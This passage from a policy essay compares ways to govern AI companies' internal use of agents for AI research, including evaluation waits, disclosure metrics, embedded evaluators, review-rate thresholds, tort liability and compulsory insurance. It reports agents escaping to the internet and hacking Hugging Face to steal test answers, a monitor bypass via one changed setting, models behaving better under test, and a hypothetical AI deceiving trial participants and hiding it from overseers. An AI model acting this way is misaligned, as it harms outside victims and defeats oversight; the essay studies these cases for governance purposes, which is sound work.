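The wait has a limited effect on safety research for the same reason it has a limited effect on capabilities. Researchers can keep using the previous model, so a two-month wait delays their progress by less than two months. Using the new model for safety research before it is checked also carries a risk. If it has hidden goals, it might produce misleading research, and the company would be relying on an untested model to decide whether other models are safe. A limited exemption for projects that people can check independently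 would recover some of the benefit of earlier use without this risk.

### What a few weeks of tests can miss

Rare misbehaviour is hard to find in a short test period. Suppose testers give a model 1,000 realistic tasks a day for 14 days and see no misbehaviour. If the tasks are independent and representative of real work, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/14,000, or one in 4,700. If they still saw none after 60 days, this limit would fall to one in 20,000. But Anthropic's agents take more than a billion actions a month. If a model misbehaved once in every million actions, the tests would probably miss it, and agents running on it would misbehave about 1,000 times a month.

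More computers would allow more tests, but no number of parallel 14-day tests will reveal a fault that appears only after a model has worked on the same project for three weeks. Wang would lengthen the wait as models improve because some problems involve large groups of agents, long projects or memories that build up over time. This is a strong argument for a wait closer to Amodei's 60 to 90 days, even if the extra weeks did little to slow progress.

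A longer wait would not help much if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them. Anthropic says that one limitation of its own risk assessment is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also warns that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that some forms of misalignment may appear only in certain contexts. Testers can make tests more realistic and examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers. The company can also limit a new model's permissions after the wait, so that any fault the tests missed does less damage.

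## The case for acting on observed use

Some researchers and policy analysts would let companies use new models for AI research while independent observers watch, and would tighten safeguards when evidence of danger appears. They accept that automated AI research could go badly wrong, but they object to imposing strict limits before anyone knows which dangers are real.

Rules written early can focus on the wrong risks. According to GovAI, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it removed radiological and nuclear risks and added the risk that a model might manipulate the training of its successors. Earlier versions had also promised a higher tier of protections that the company never clearly defined. The new version left a gap by dropping earlier references to cyber operations. Less than five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

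Actual use also exposes faults that testing a model alone cannot. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. The monitors covered only activity that the system attributed to Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Changing a single setting made an agent's work appear to come from elsewhere, so the monitors would probably miss it. This fault was in the software around the model, not in the model itself.

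Strict rules may also be easier to agree on if they take effect only when evidence shows they are needed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues in its August 2026 report that people who disagree about how far AI will speed up research could still agree on a threshold for action. Suppose a limit on research would cost a company $1 billion. An immediate limit would cost that much whoever turned out to be right, but an executive who sees only a 5% chance of ever reaching the threshold would expect a limit that starts there to cost $50 million, and might accept it. Someone who thinks the threshold is close would still get a limit when it matters.

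### The dispute over evidence-based policy

This argument was first made about AI regulation in general. In 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, 17 researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

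Those researchers and three colleagues expanded the argument in July 2025. They acknowledged that acting early may produce useless rules, while waiting may leave society exposed, so they proposed that governments speed up the collection of evidence. Companies would test models before release and disclose more about their safety practices. Governments would gather reports of harm and protect outside researchers from legal action. The researchers wanted to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They listed loss of control over AI among the risks with only partial evidence, and saw experts' disagreement about such risks as a reason to study them faster. They also favoured deciding in advance which evidence should lead to which response.

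Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, had already replied to the 2024 article. They argued that demanding strong evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get, because companies hold much of it and choose what to release. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Companies also have a reason not to record dangers, since lawyers warn that such records can cause them to lose a lawsuit.

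Industry also pays for much AI research. Casper and his co-authors pointed out that five of the 17 researchers had business ties that the 2024 article did not disclose. They compared calls for more evidence to the tactics that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to delay regulation. The article's 2025 version disclosed several of its authors' business ties and warned of the same tactics, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

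A good safety record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded during its tenth launch, in 1986. Even if the chance of disaster had been one in ten per flight, the shuttle would have had a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of completing nine flights safely. A company whose agents have caused no serious harm for nine months may likewise have learned little about the risk, especially if it has replaced the model twice in that time.

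Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what a company may do, such as a ban on a food ingredient, from rules about how it does it, such as a requirement to print nutrition facts. They argue that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but that it is a reason to adopt disclosure rules immediately. They list 15 such measures. For example, companies would register their most advanced models even if they never released them, document how they use computing power, and record whether they have a procedure for shutting a model down.

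Both sides would support most of these measures. They differ mainly on how much proof a government needs before it limits what companies may do. On automated AI research, Casper and his co-authors make the stronger argument about who holds the evidence. Anthropic itself writes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. A government that waits for proof without requiring disclosure therefore depends on companies to volunteer the evidence for restricting them.

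### What to measure and disclose

IFP has proposed figures that companies should share about their internal use of AI, and so have Charnock, Moreno and colleagues. The table lists some of these figures and how each could mislead.

| What to measure | Possible figure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI | Computing power spent on experiments that AI designed, compared with those that people designed | A few expensive experiments may dominate the total |
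| Oversight of agents | Share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | A hurried approval counts as a review |
| Autonomy | How long agents usually work without direction: seconds, minutes, hours or days | Long tasks may be harmless and short ones dangerous |
| Allocation of computing power | Division among training, research experiments and serving customers | One job may serve several purposes |
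| Gap between internal and public models | Scores on the same tests | Both models may score close to the maximum |

Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, and news that a company had moved much of its computing power into internal research could also push rivals to do the same. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues therefore propose publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence. Companies would report test scores after each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever came first.

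IFP generally prefers public disclosure, but it would not make companies publish their figures on automation. It would have Congress protect whistleblowers and require disclosure only about risk management, incidents and how companies intend their models to behave. A company close to a threshold could therefore stop publishing the relevant figure, which is a weakness in a plan that relies on thresholds. IFP partly makes up for this by proposing that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, place staff inside the companies.

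Some safeguards also have to be ready before there is evidence to trigger them. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends four that would apply once agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development, including tools to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power. A company that does not already track its computing power could not meet that requirement on the day it took effect. METR has found that companies differ in how thoroughly they track it.

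### Evaluators inside the company

Companies could report all these figures themselves, but outsiders would have no way to check them. The most developed solution is to embed evaluators in the companies. Similarly, American regulators station at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant and keep a continuous presence at the largest banks.

The design by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI governance research centre GovAI, covers how well a company monitors its agents, whether the agents can get around their restrictions, and whether models remain aligned throughout training and use. Evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, and could test the monitoring systems, interview staff and read incident reports. If the company refused a request for information, it would have to explain why.

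The evaluators would work at the company continuously and investigate further after a serious incident or a major change. They would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, and the evaluators would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board and, under a later extension of the scheme, to a government body. To protect their independence, evaluators could not accept payments that depended on their findings.

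Two early assessments show why the terms matter. METR's one evaluator at Anthropic found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, and the company fixed it within 24 hours. But METR's public report describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic had refused. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research had two days on site to investigate the Hugging Face incident, which they later extended to six. They could not question the model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

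The later agreements are stronger. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access. Under the terms it announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, it cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

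Suppose evaluators find a problem at the start of a quarter and are due to publish it 90 days later, but agree to a further 30-day delay. The public would learn of it after about four months. By then, the length of the tasks that models can complete may have doubled. Public reports are therefore too slow to serve as the main trigger. Evaluators need a way to alert someone who can act within days, and in the GovAI design that person is still an employee of the company.

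### Building the brakes first

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that AI company employees published on 28 July 2026, called for building the ability to slow AI development before it is needed. The letter warns that capabilities could advance faster than people can understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It says society may need "the option to buy time", but the tools to slow the whole industry do not yet exist. The signatories wanted the US government to help build them. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

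More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed the letter by the next day, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. According to one count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed.

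The letter attracted people who disagree about what should happen next. Of two OpenAI employees, Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan, while Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after the Hugging Face incident that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who believes AI could wipe out humanity, thought the letter was "softpedaling" the danger.

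IFP turned the request into 23 recommendations. It did not think the evidence in August justified slowing research, and it wanted early measures that would be cheap or useful even if the risks proved small. CAISI would receive at least $84 million a year and write guidelines on thresholds, human oversight and how to divide resources between capabilities and safety. Other recommendations cover better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, tighter controls on chip exports, and technology for verifying how data centres use their computing power. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) compares AI development to a car with an accelerator but no brake or instruments, and sees the plan as a way to add both. Clark co-founded Anthropic and signed the letter.

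If a company crossed a threshold, IFP would encourage it to move staff and computing power out of the riskiest automated research. Those resources could go to safety research, stronger defences for society or wider use of existing AI. AI capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

The case for preparation holds even if experts disagree about the risk. Experts at a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, disagreed about how likely extreme outcomes were, but the workshop report still called automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise".

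It is less clear that preparation has to come before any limits. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies pace development with "essentially no further preparation". IFP accepts that the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce limits domestically today. But it worries that limits in the United States alone could put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones, and that a reliable international agreement would probably need better verification. The argument for preparing first is therefore much stronger for an international slowdown than for an American rule.

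### Does a trigger bind anyone when it is reached?

Agreeing on a trigger is easier than acting on it. Anthropic's original promise to pause let the company lower its protections if competitors did not have similar ones, and GovAI's reviewers had always thought a pause unlikely. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to announce that it had reached a threshold, because doing so could require very expensive protections or a pause.

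The 2026 rewrite reduced that temptation by weakening the consequences of crossing a threshold. The previous version required Anthropic to explain how it had made the risks acceptable once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Version 3.0 removed both that threshold and the requirement. At the remaining threshold for automated research, Anthropic promised only to pursue goals that it described as "no hard commitments". This probably made it easier for the company to declare in November that it had crossed the current version of the threshold. Weaker consequences may lead to more honest reports, but they also provide less protection when the danger is real.

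IFP's thresholds have the same weakness. Crossing one "would trigger consideration" of moving resources, and companies would not have to follow the guidelines exactly. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a firmer response, in which a developer would pause certain research each time its model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers that learn of the failure would pause too, which reduces the penalty for being the first to report a problem.

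A rule for automated AI research could link a measurement directly to a limit. For example, a law could require a company to reduce the computing power its agents use if qualified staff review less than 60% of the changes those agents make to its training code in any four-week period. The new amount would be the current amount multiplied by the reviewed share and divided by 60%. The same formula would let the amount rise again, up to its original level, once staff review more than 60%.

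At first, agents make 10,000 changes in four weeks and staff review 8,000 of them, or 80%. A new model then doubles the agents' output to 20,000. Staff can still review only 8,000, or 40%, so the company must cut the agents' computing power to 40/60, or two-thirds, of its original level. If output falls in proportion, the agents make about 13,300 changes and the reviewed share rises to 60%. The table compares this with a rule that only requires the company to report the reviewed share.

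| Four-week period | What happens | Report only: computing power | Report only: share reviewed | Automatic limit: computing power | Automatic limit: share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents use the old model | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | A new model doubles output | 100% | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| 3 | The limit takes effect | 100% | 40% | 67% | 60% |
| 4 | Another model doubles output again | 100% | 20% | 67% | 30% |
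| 5 | The limit tightens | 100% | 20% | 33% | 60% |

If the law only requires reporting, the company can comply fully while the reviewed share falls to 20%. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill introduced in June 2026, takes this approach. According to IFP, it would require a report on an internal model that had shown it could materially accelerate or automate AI research. Officials who received the report would still have to decide what to do, find the legal power to do it and overcome any objections from the company.

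Research continues under the automatic limit. In the fifth period, the agents make about a third more changes than they did at the start, with a third of the computing power. The company could use the rest to serve customers or study safety. It could also avoid the first cut by reviewing 12,000 changes instead of 8,000, which gives it a reason to hire reviewers or develop better ways to check code.

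But the limit also gives the company a reason to manipulate the figure. Staff might approve changes without reading them, or agents might combine ten small changes into one large one. An embedded evaluator could re-examine a random sample of reviews and measure the amount of code as well as the number of changes. The 60% threshold is a guess. If most of the unreviewed changes are harmless, the company loses research time for little benefit, although it can recover the computing power as soon as its review rate improves. The limit takes effect four weeks late, so it cannot prevent damage from the first unreviewed changes.

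Whether the limit binds also depends on who can change it. A company that put the same rule in its own safety framework could later weaken it. If the rule were law, a legislature could still repeal it, but no company could do so alone. The law would also apply to the company's competitors, which would remove much of the pressure that led Anthropic to abandon its promise.

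## The case for liability after harm, and the firm that cannot pay

A rule such as the 60% review threshold requires legislators to pick a number before anyone knows which number is right. Under liability, the company decides how many of its agents' changes to review, and pays if a change it missed hurts somebody.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, should be the main way of governing advanced AI. Tort law already applies to AI companies. Weil reasons that these companies gain from a powerful model while outsiders bear much of the risk, and that the companies would have a reason to prevent harm if they had to pay for it.

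Legislators can also adopt liability without first agreeing on how large the danger is. As Weil (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Liability*, strict rules impose costs from the start, so people first have to agree that the risk justifies them. Suppose one legislator thinks automated AI research has a one-in-ten chance of causing serious harm and another puts the chance at one in 10,000. They are unlikely to agree on a licensing system, but both could vote to make companies pay for any harm they cause, since the second legislator would expect such a law to cost the companies very little.

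Liability would also give a company a reason to use what it knows about its own agents and monitors, most of which a regulator doesn't know. Once a regulator has approved a model, the company has little reason to make it safer, but liability gives it a reason for as long as the model is in use. Weil suggests, for example, that a liable company might test a model before using it widely in-house. The incentive also grows as models become more dangerous, because larger or more likely harms increase the damages the company can expect to pay.

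### Negligence or strict liability?

Weil prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. In negligence cases, courts seldom ask whether an activity was worth its risk, so Weil expects them to ask AI companies only narrow questions, such as whether they used well-established safety techniques. Those techniques may not be enough, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. Strict liability would reward a company for inventing better ones.

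Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill that applies this idea to AI agents. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly sends fraudulent emails and steals people's identities. Under current law, the victims would have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Under the bill, they could hold the developer liable by showing only that the conduct would be a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

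*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes that courts reach a similar result by applying to advanced AI the strict liability they already use for explosives. But courts rarely extend this liability to new activities, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024).

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability over strict liability. Strict liability makes a company pay for all the harm from its model, although much of the benefit goes to other people. A model that teaches programming might teach thousands of honest students and one thief. Making the developer pay for the theft, however careful it had been, could discourage it from offering the lessons.

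Ramakrishnan also thinks Weil underestimates negligence law. Courts have accepted that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, so they could find it negligent to release a model that nobody knows how to control. If a model did something that would be a serious crime for a person, Ramakrishnan would let the victim's case go to a jury without further proof of carelessness. In practice, this would bring negligence close to strict liability for the worst misbehaviour.

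For automated AI research, negligence has the advantage of covering models that a company never releases. Product liability, the set of rules for defective goods, applies only to products a company sells or distributes. It would not cover a research agent that broke out of the company's systems or a model that was stolen before release.

### Why a company that cannot pay spends too little on care

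Liability gives a company no reason to worry about damages beyond what it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm but will act as if the harm were $30,000.

As before, society wants to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm, which is *x* + *p*(*x*)*L* for a catastrophe that would cause a loss *L*. The company has assets *A*, and if a catastrophe happens, a court will hold it liable with probability *q*. It therefore minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*qA*.

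Suppose that *p*(*x*) = *p*₀*e*^(−*kx*), where *p*₀ is the probability of a catastrophe if the company spends nothing on care, and *k* measures how quickly spending reduces it. One more dollar of care prevents *kp*₀*e*^(−*kx*)*L* dollars of expected harm. Spending is worthwhile until this amount falls to one dollar, which happens at

*x* = (1/*k*) ln(*kp*₀*L*).

The company does the same calculation with *qA* in place of *L*, so it stops at (1/*k*) ln(*kp*₀*qA*). As long as both amounts are positive, the difference between them is

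underspending = (1/*k*) ln(*L*/(*qA*)).

Suppose 1/*k* is $100 million, so every extra $69 million of care halves the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose also that the loss is $10 trillion, the company's assets are $500 billion and the chance of being held liable is 20%. Then *qA* is $100 billion, one-hundredth of the loss, and the company underspends by $100 million × ln(100), or about $460 million. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real company.

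If the probability of a catastrophe is 1% when the company takes no care, the company should spend $691 million on care, which would reduce the probability to one in 100,000. Instead it spends $230 million, which leaves the probability at one in 1,000. The company saves about $460 million, and the expected harm to everyone else rises from $100 million to $10 billion.

About $300 million of the underspending arises because the company cannot pay the full loss, and the other $160 million because it may escape liability. Economists have often treated these as one problem, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* proposes separating them. The remedies differ, because multiplying damages to make up for lawsuits that are never brought does not affect a company that is already losing everything it owns.

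Shavell found that a negligence rule causes less underspending than strict liability, because a company that meets the court's standard pays no damages. In Ramakrishnan's example, a company with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table show the cost of each programme plus the expected loss.

| Safety programme | Cost ($m) | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to the company under strict liability ($m) | Total cost to society ($m) |
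|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

Under strict liability, the company chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is best for society. Under negligence, if the court accepts the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company can spend $50 million on it and owe nothing, which is cheaper than the $60 million it would expect to spend on the basic programme and liability together. But if the court requires the comprehensive programme, the company will still choose the basic one, because the comprehensive programme would cost another $190 million and avoid an expected payment of only $50 million. On these figures, negligence would not give the company the significant incentive to adopt even the comprehensive programme that Ramakrishnan thinks it would.

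The advantage of negligence also depends on Shavell's simplifying assumption that taking care does not use up the company's money. Security and monitoring do use it up, and *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can then lead to more care than negligence. Shavell considered this effect unimportant, and it would be very small for a company with $500 billion that spends a few hundred million dollars on care.

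A company that has already caused a disaster may become more reckless. Suppose it has $500 billion and expects a court to award $600 billion against it in two years. It could start a project with a 30% chance of gaining $200 billion and a 70% chance of losing $200 billion. The project loses $80 billion on average, but it gives a company that would otherwise certainly go bankrupt a 30% chance of surviving with $100 billion. Ramakrishnan warns that for an AI company, such a gamble might mean racing even faster towards superhuman AI.

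### Harm that never reaches a court

People can sue for damages only after something has injured them, so a model that misbehaves inside the company may leave nobody with a claim. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet without permission in May 2026 but didn't breach Hugging Face until July. They were trying to steal the answers to the test they were taking, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). The risk had been growing for two months before there was an outside victim who could sue.

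A victim also has to know whom to sue, and a hospital or a small business might never find out. Even Hugging Face, a technology company, did not know whose models had attacked it until five days after it announced the breach, according to Cameron's *The five-day gap*.

A victim who knows about the harm may still prefer not to sue. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. A legal nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued instead in September.

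The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law. It also relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The nonprofit wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI says the case has no merit. A court order could prevent a repeat, but if victims do not seek damages, the company does not face the cost that is supposed to make it careful.

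Proving the cause is another difficulty. A victim who can show that a company tested its model too little must usually also show that more testing would have prevented the injury. Weil considers this a reason to prefer strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when there is strong evidence of carelessness, as they did for workers with cancer from asbestos. Courts also may not need to understand how a model works internally. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes the law professor Anat Lior, who notes that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone.

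These arguments help when a model directly injures someone, but less when the harm comes from a flaw that a retired model introduced into its successor. A negligence case might require the victim to trace the flaw to the retired model, while strict liability would at least let the victim sue over the successor without doing so.

Liability is even harder to impose when one company's actions lead another to cause harm. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model that Chinese developers learn from, which puts pressure on OpenAI to move faster and take less care. If OpenAI then releases a model that injures someone, no court would make Meta pay. Automated AI research could have the same effect without any publication if rivals cut back on testing after hearing that one company's agents have doubled its pace.

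Finally, if a catastrophe left no working court, *q* in the formula would be close to zero, however much the company owned.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts cannot collect damages for the worst catastrophes, so Weil proposes that they charge a company for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident shows that the company has been taking it. They would do this through punitive damages, which a company pays on top of compensation.

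In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its overseers. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would have cost $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion. It therefore awards each participant another $20 million, bringing the total to $2.01 billion. A large AI company could afford that but could never pay $1 trillion.

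American law does not yet allow such an award. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to let them greatly exceed compensation. Here they would be 200 times as large as the compensation. Weil thinks that state courts could change these rules but that legislation would give companies clearer notice.

The size of the award would depend on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. If the company's expert put it at 0.02% and the victims' expert put it at 2%, the jury would have to choose between $200 million and $20 billion. Weil answers that any policy for reducing AI risk relies on some such estimate. He adds that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed, while a regulator has to make one earlier, with less evidence. This is a fair reply to people who prefer detailed rules, but a regulator can require a company to protect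 its weights without putting an exact figure on the risk.

Weil accepts that the method has a more serious limit, since it fails if smaller warnings seldom precede catastrophes. A company could also concentrate on preventing the warnings. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes a formula that reduces the incentive to do this. Under this formula, a precaution that made ordinary accidents rarer would not lower the punitive damages a company could expect unless it eliminated those accidents altogether. But a developer would still pay no damages in advance if its model behaved perfectly until it could do enormous damage.

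### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could pay what a company cannot, but the companies that need it most have little reason to buy it. If Shavell's person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000 loss, 70% of the premium would go toward harm they would never have had to pay for. A law can solve this by making insurance compulsory. Weil would require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer that the model was safe enough or raised the money to insure itself.

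In the example with a $10 trillion loss, the company spends $230 million on care and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing the catastrophe. A court would hold it liable only 20% of the time, so an insurer covering the whole loss would expect to pay $2 billion and would charge at least that much. If the company spent another $300 million on care, the fair premium would fall to $100 million. The company would spend the money if the insurer could see the improvement and lower the price.

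Compulsory insurance can make a company less careful if the insurer cannot see how much care it takes. In Shavell's model, a fully insured company then takes no care, because its premium is the same whatever it does and it no longer risks its own assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) also distinguishes between insurers that can observe a company's care and those that cannot.

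Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that state officials had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Start-ups are trying to fill the gap by helping insurers price these risks, according to an employee of one such firm writing for the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. But insurers usually cap what they will pay, and none could pay $10 trillion.

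AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising money through catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up the money in advance and receive regular payments from the AI company, but could lose their money if a defined catastrophe occurred. This would add to the pool of money, but not enough to cover the very worst cases.

Insurance also cannot replace liability. If victims have no right to compensation, the insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to charge a careless company more. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a California working group that had suggested insurance alone might be enough.

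### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Gil Friedman, 2025) proposes that the law make the company responsible for a catastrophe pay until it runs out of money, and then make the other leading AI companies pay the rest. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, which officials might estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. American states already use a similar arrangement when an insurance company fails.

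The main aim of making companies liable for a rival's disaster is to get them to watch one another. A company that might have to pay has a reason to share its safety tools and to press the rival for outside audits. Gil Friedman would exempt agreements on such safety measures from competition law if necessary.

The responsible company would have no more to lose than before, so any extra care would have to come from pressure by its rivals. But rivals know little about the company's internal models, and the company would be reluctant to show them its most valuable research. A formula based on computing power and revenue would also charge a large, careful company more than a small, reckless one. And Gil Friedman acknowledges that if courts rarely found the responsible company liable, its rivals would have no reason to fear having to pay.

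The next table applies the three remedies to the $10 trillion example. For near misses, the award equals the expected loss from a catastrophe. For insurance, the insurer can observe the company's care and charges a fair premium.

| Arrangement | Underspending on care ($m) |
|---|---|
| Liability alone | 460 |
| Near-miss damages, if the company has a 1% chance of facing such an award | 390 |
| Near-miss damages, if that chance is 10% | 220 |
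| Insurance, if it and the company's assets together cover $1 trillion | 390 |
| Insurance for the full $10 trillion | 160 |
| Five companies with $500 billion each share the bill and act as one | 300 |

Insurance for the full loss comes closest to the ideal, but no market could supply it. Even the smaller cover in the table would require a $500 billion policy on top of the company's own $500 billion, and would close less than a sixth of the gap. Near-miss damages look more promising if dangerous models tend to cause small accidents before large ones. The Hugging Face breach is some evidence that they do.

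### Why some lawyers prefer regulation

Van der Merwe and his co-authors concluded in 2024 that they would probably choose regulation over liability if they had to pick one. They valued liability as a stopgap until regulation arrived and as a supplement afterwards. But they noted that years or even decades can pass between a lawsuit and its final judgment, and that most cases settle before a court can clarify the law.

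They also worried that liability would leave the riskiest decisions to the most optimistic companies. Suppose five companies are each considering a model that has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. They estimate that chance at 0.2%, 0.6%, 1%, 1.4% and 1.8%, and each will go ahead only if its estimate is below 0.5%. Their average estimate is correct, but only the company that most underestimates the danger goes ahead. A rule that applied to all five would not depend on their estimates. Weil's answer is to require insurance, so that an optimistic company would have to convince a more cautious insurer.

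Liability may also discourage companies from looking for dangers, since records of a known risk can help victims in court. Ramakrishnan thinks this makes liability partly counterproductive for advanced AI, because society depends on developers to discover what their models might do. The problem is especially serious for in-house research, because a company that kept fewer records of its agents' work would also leave less evidence of any harm they caused.

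Legislators could increase damages for a company that failed to look for harm or to hire independent evaluators. They could also make directors personally liable after a catastrophe, since directors might otherwise lose little when the company went bankrupt. Ramakrishnan considers these ideas worth studying but doubts that they would be enough.

In September 2024, Ramakrishnan argued that it might be too early for detailed regulation and that the United States should build on tort law. By 2026, dangerous capabilities were emerging, and Ramakrishnan called for laws requiring developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone was hurt, with independent experts to check their work. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are also sceptical of relying on lawsuits and insurers.

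Weil, too, sees a place for other policies. Even a company facing full liability might be unable to keep a hostile state from stealing its weights, so Weil would consider security rules and direct government help. In an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil adds that liability does not solve the shortage of safety research, since the research benefits many companies besides the one that pays for it. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which policy to rely on most. For catastrophes that no company could pay for, the sceptics have the better argument, because every remedy in the table leaves a large gap or depends on a warning that may not come.

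### The incentive can come before the payment

A company pays damages only after harm, but it can respond to the prospect of paying them years earlier. Weil stresses that the expectation of liability changes a company's decisions. Suppose a legislature announced in January 2027 that developers would be strictly liable for harm from any model they trained from then on. A company planning a training run for March would immediately have a reason to improve its security, add monitors or train a smaller model first. It would have this incentive even if nobody had yet detected a dangerous capability.

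The delay in payment weakens the incentive less than the limit on what a company can pay does. If a company discounts future costs by 15% a year, damages due in five years count for about half as much today. In the $10 trillion example, that would reduce its spending on care by about $70 million, while its inability to pay in full would reduce it by $300 million. A company that expected to win a decisive race within two years might discount the future much more heavily, and at 50% a year the same delay would reduce its spending by about $200 million.

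Companies can respond early only if they know the law early. Legislation can give them years of notice, which court rulings cannot. But even clear notice may not be enough, since California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Compulsory insurance would make a company pay something in advance, because it owes the premium whether or not harm follows. Weil would require insurance when a company deploys a model. For automated AI research, the law would have to require it before training or internal use, since a company may never release the model that does the research.

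## Can acceleration and misbehaviour be detected in time?

Safeguards that take effect on evidence depend on a short detection lag, the time between a capability, misbehaviour or acceleration arising and someone able to act learning of it. A regulator using such safeguards, like an insurer that cannot see inside an AI company, learns of trouble only when somebody reports it. In practice, four moments matter: the event happens, the company notices, an outsider learns of it, and someone acts.

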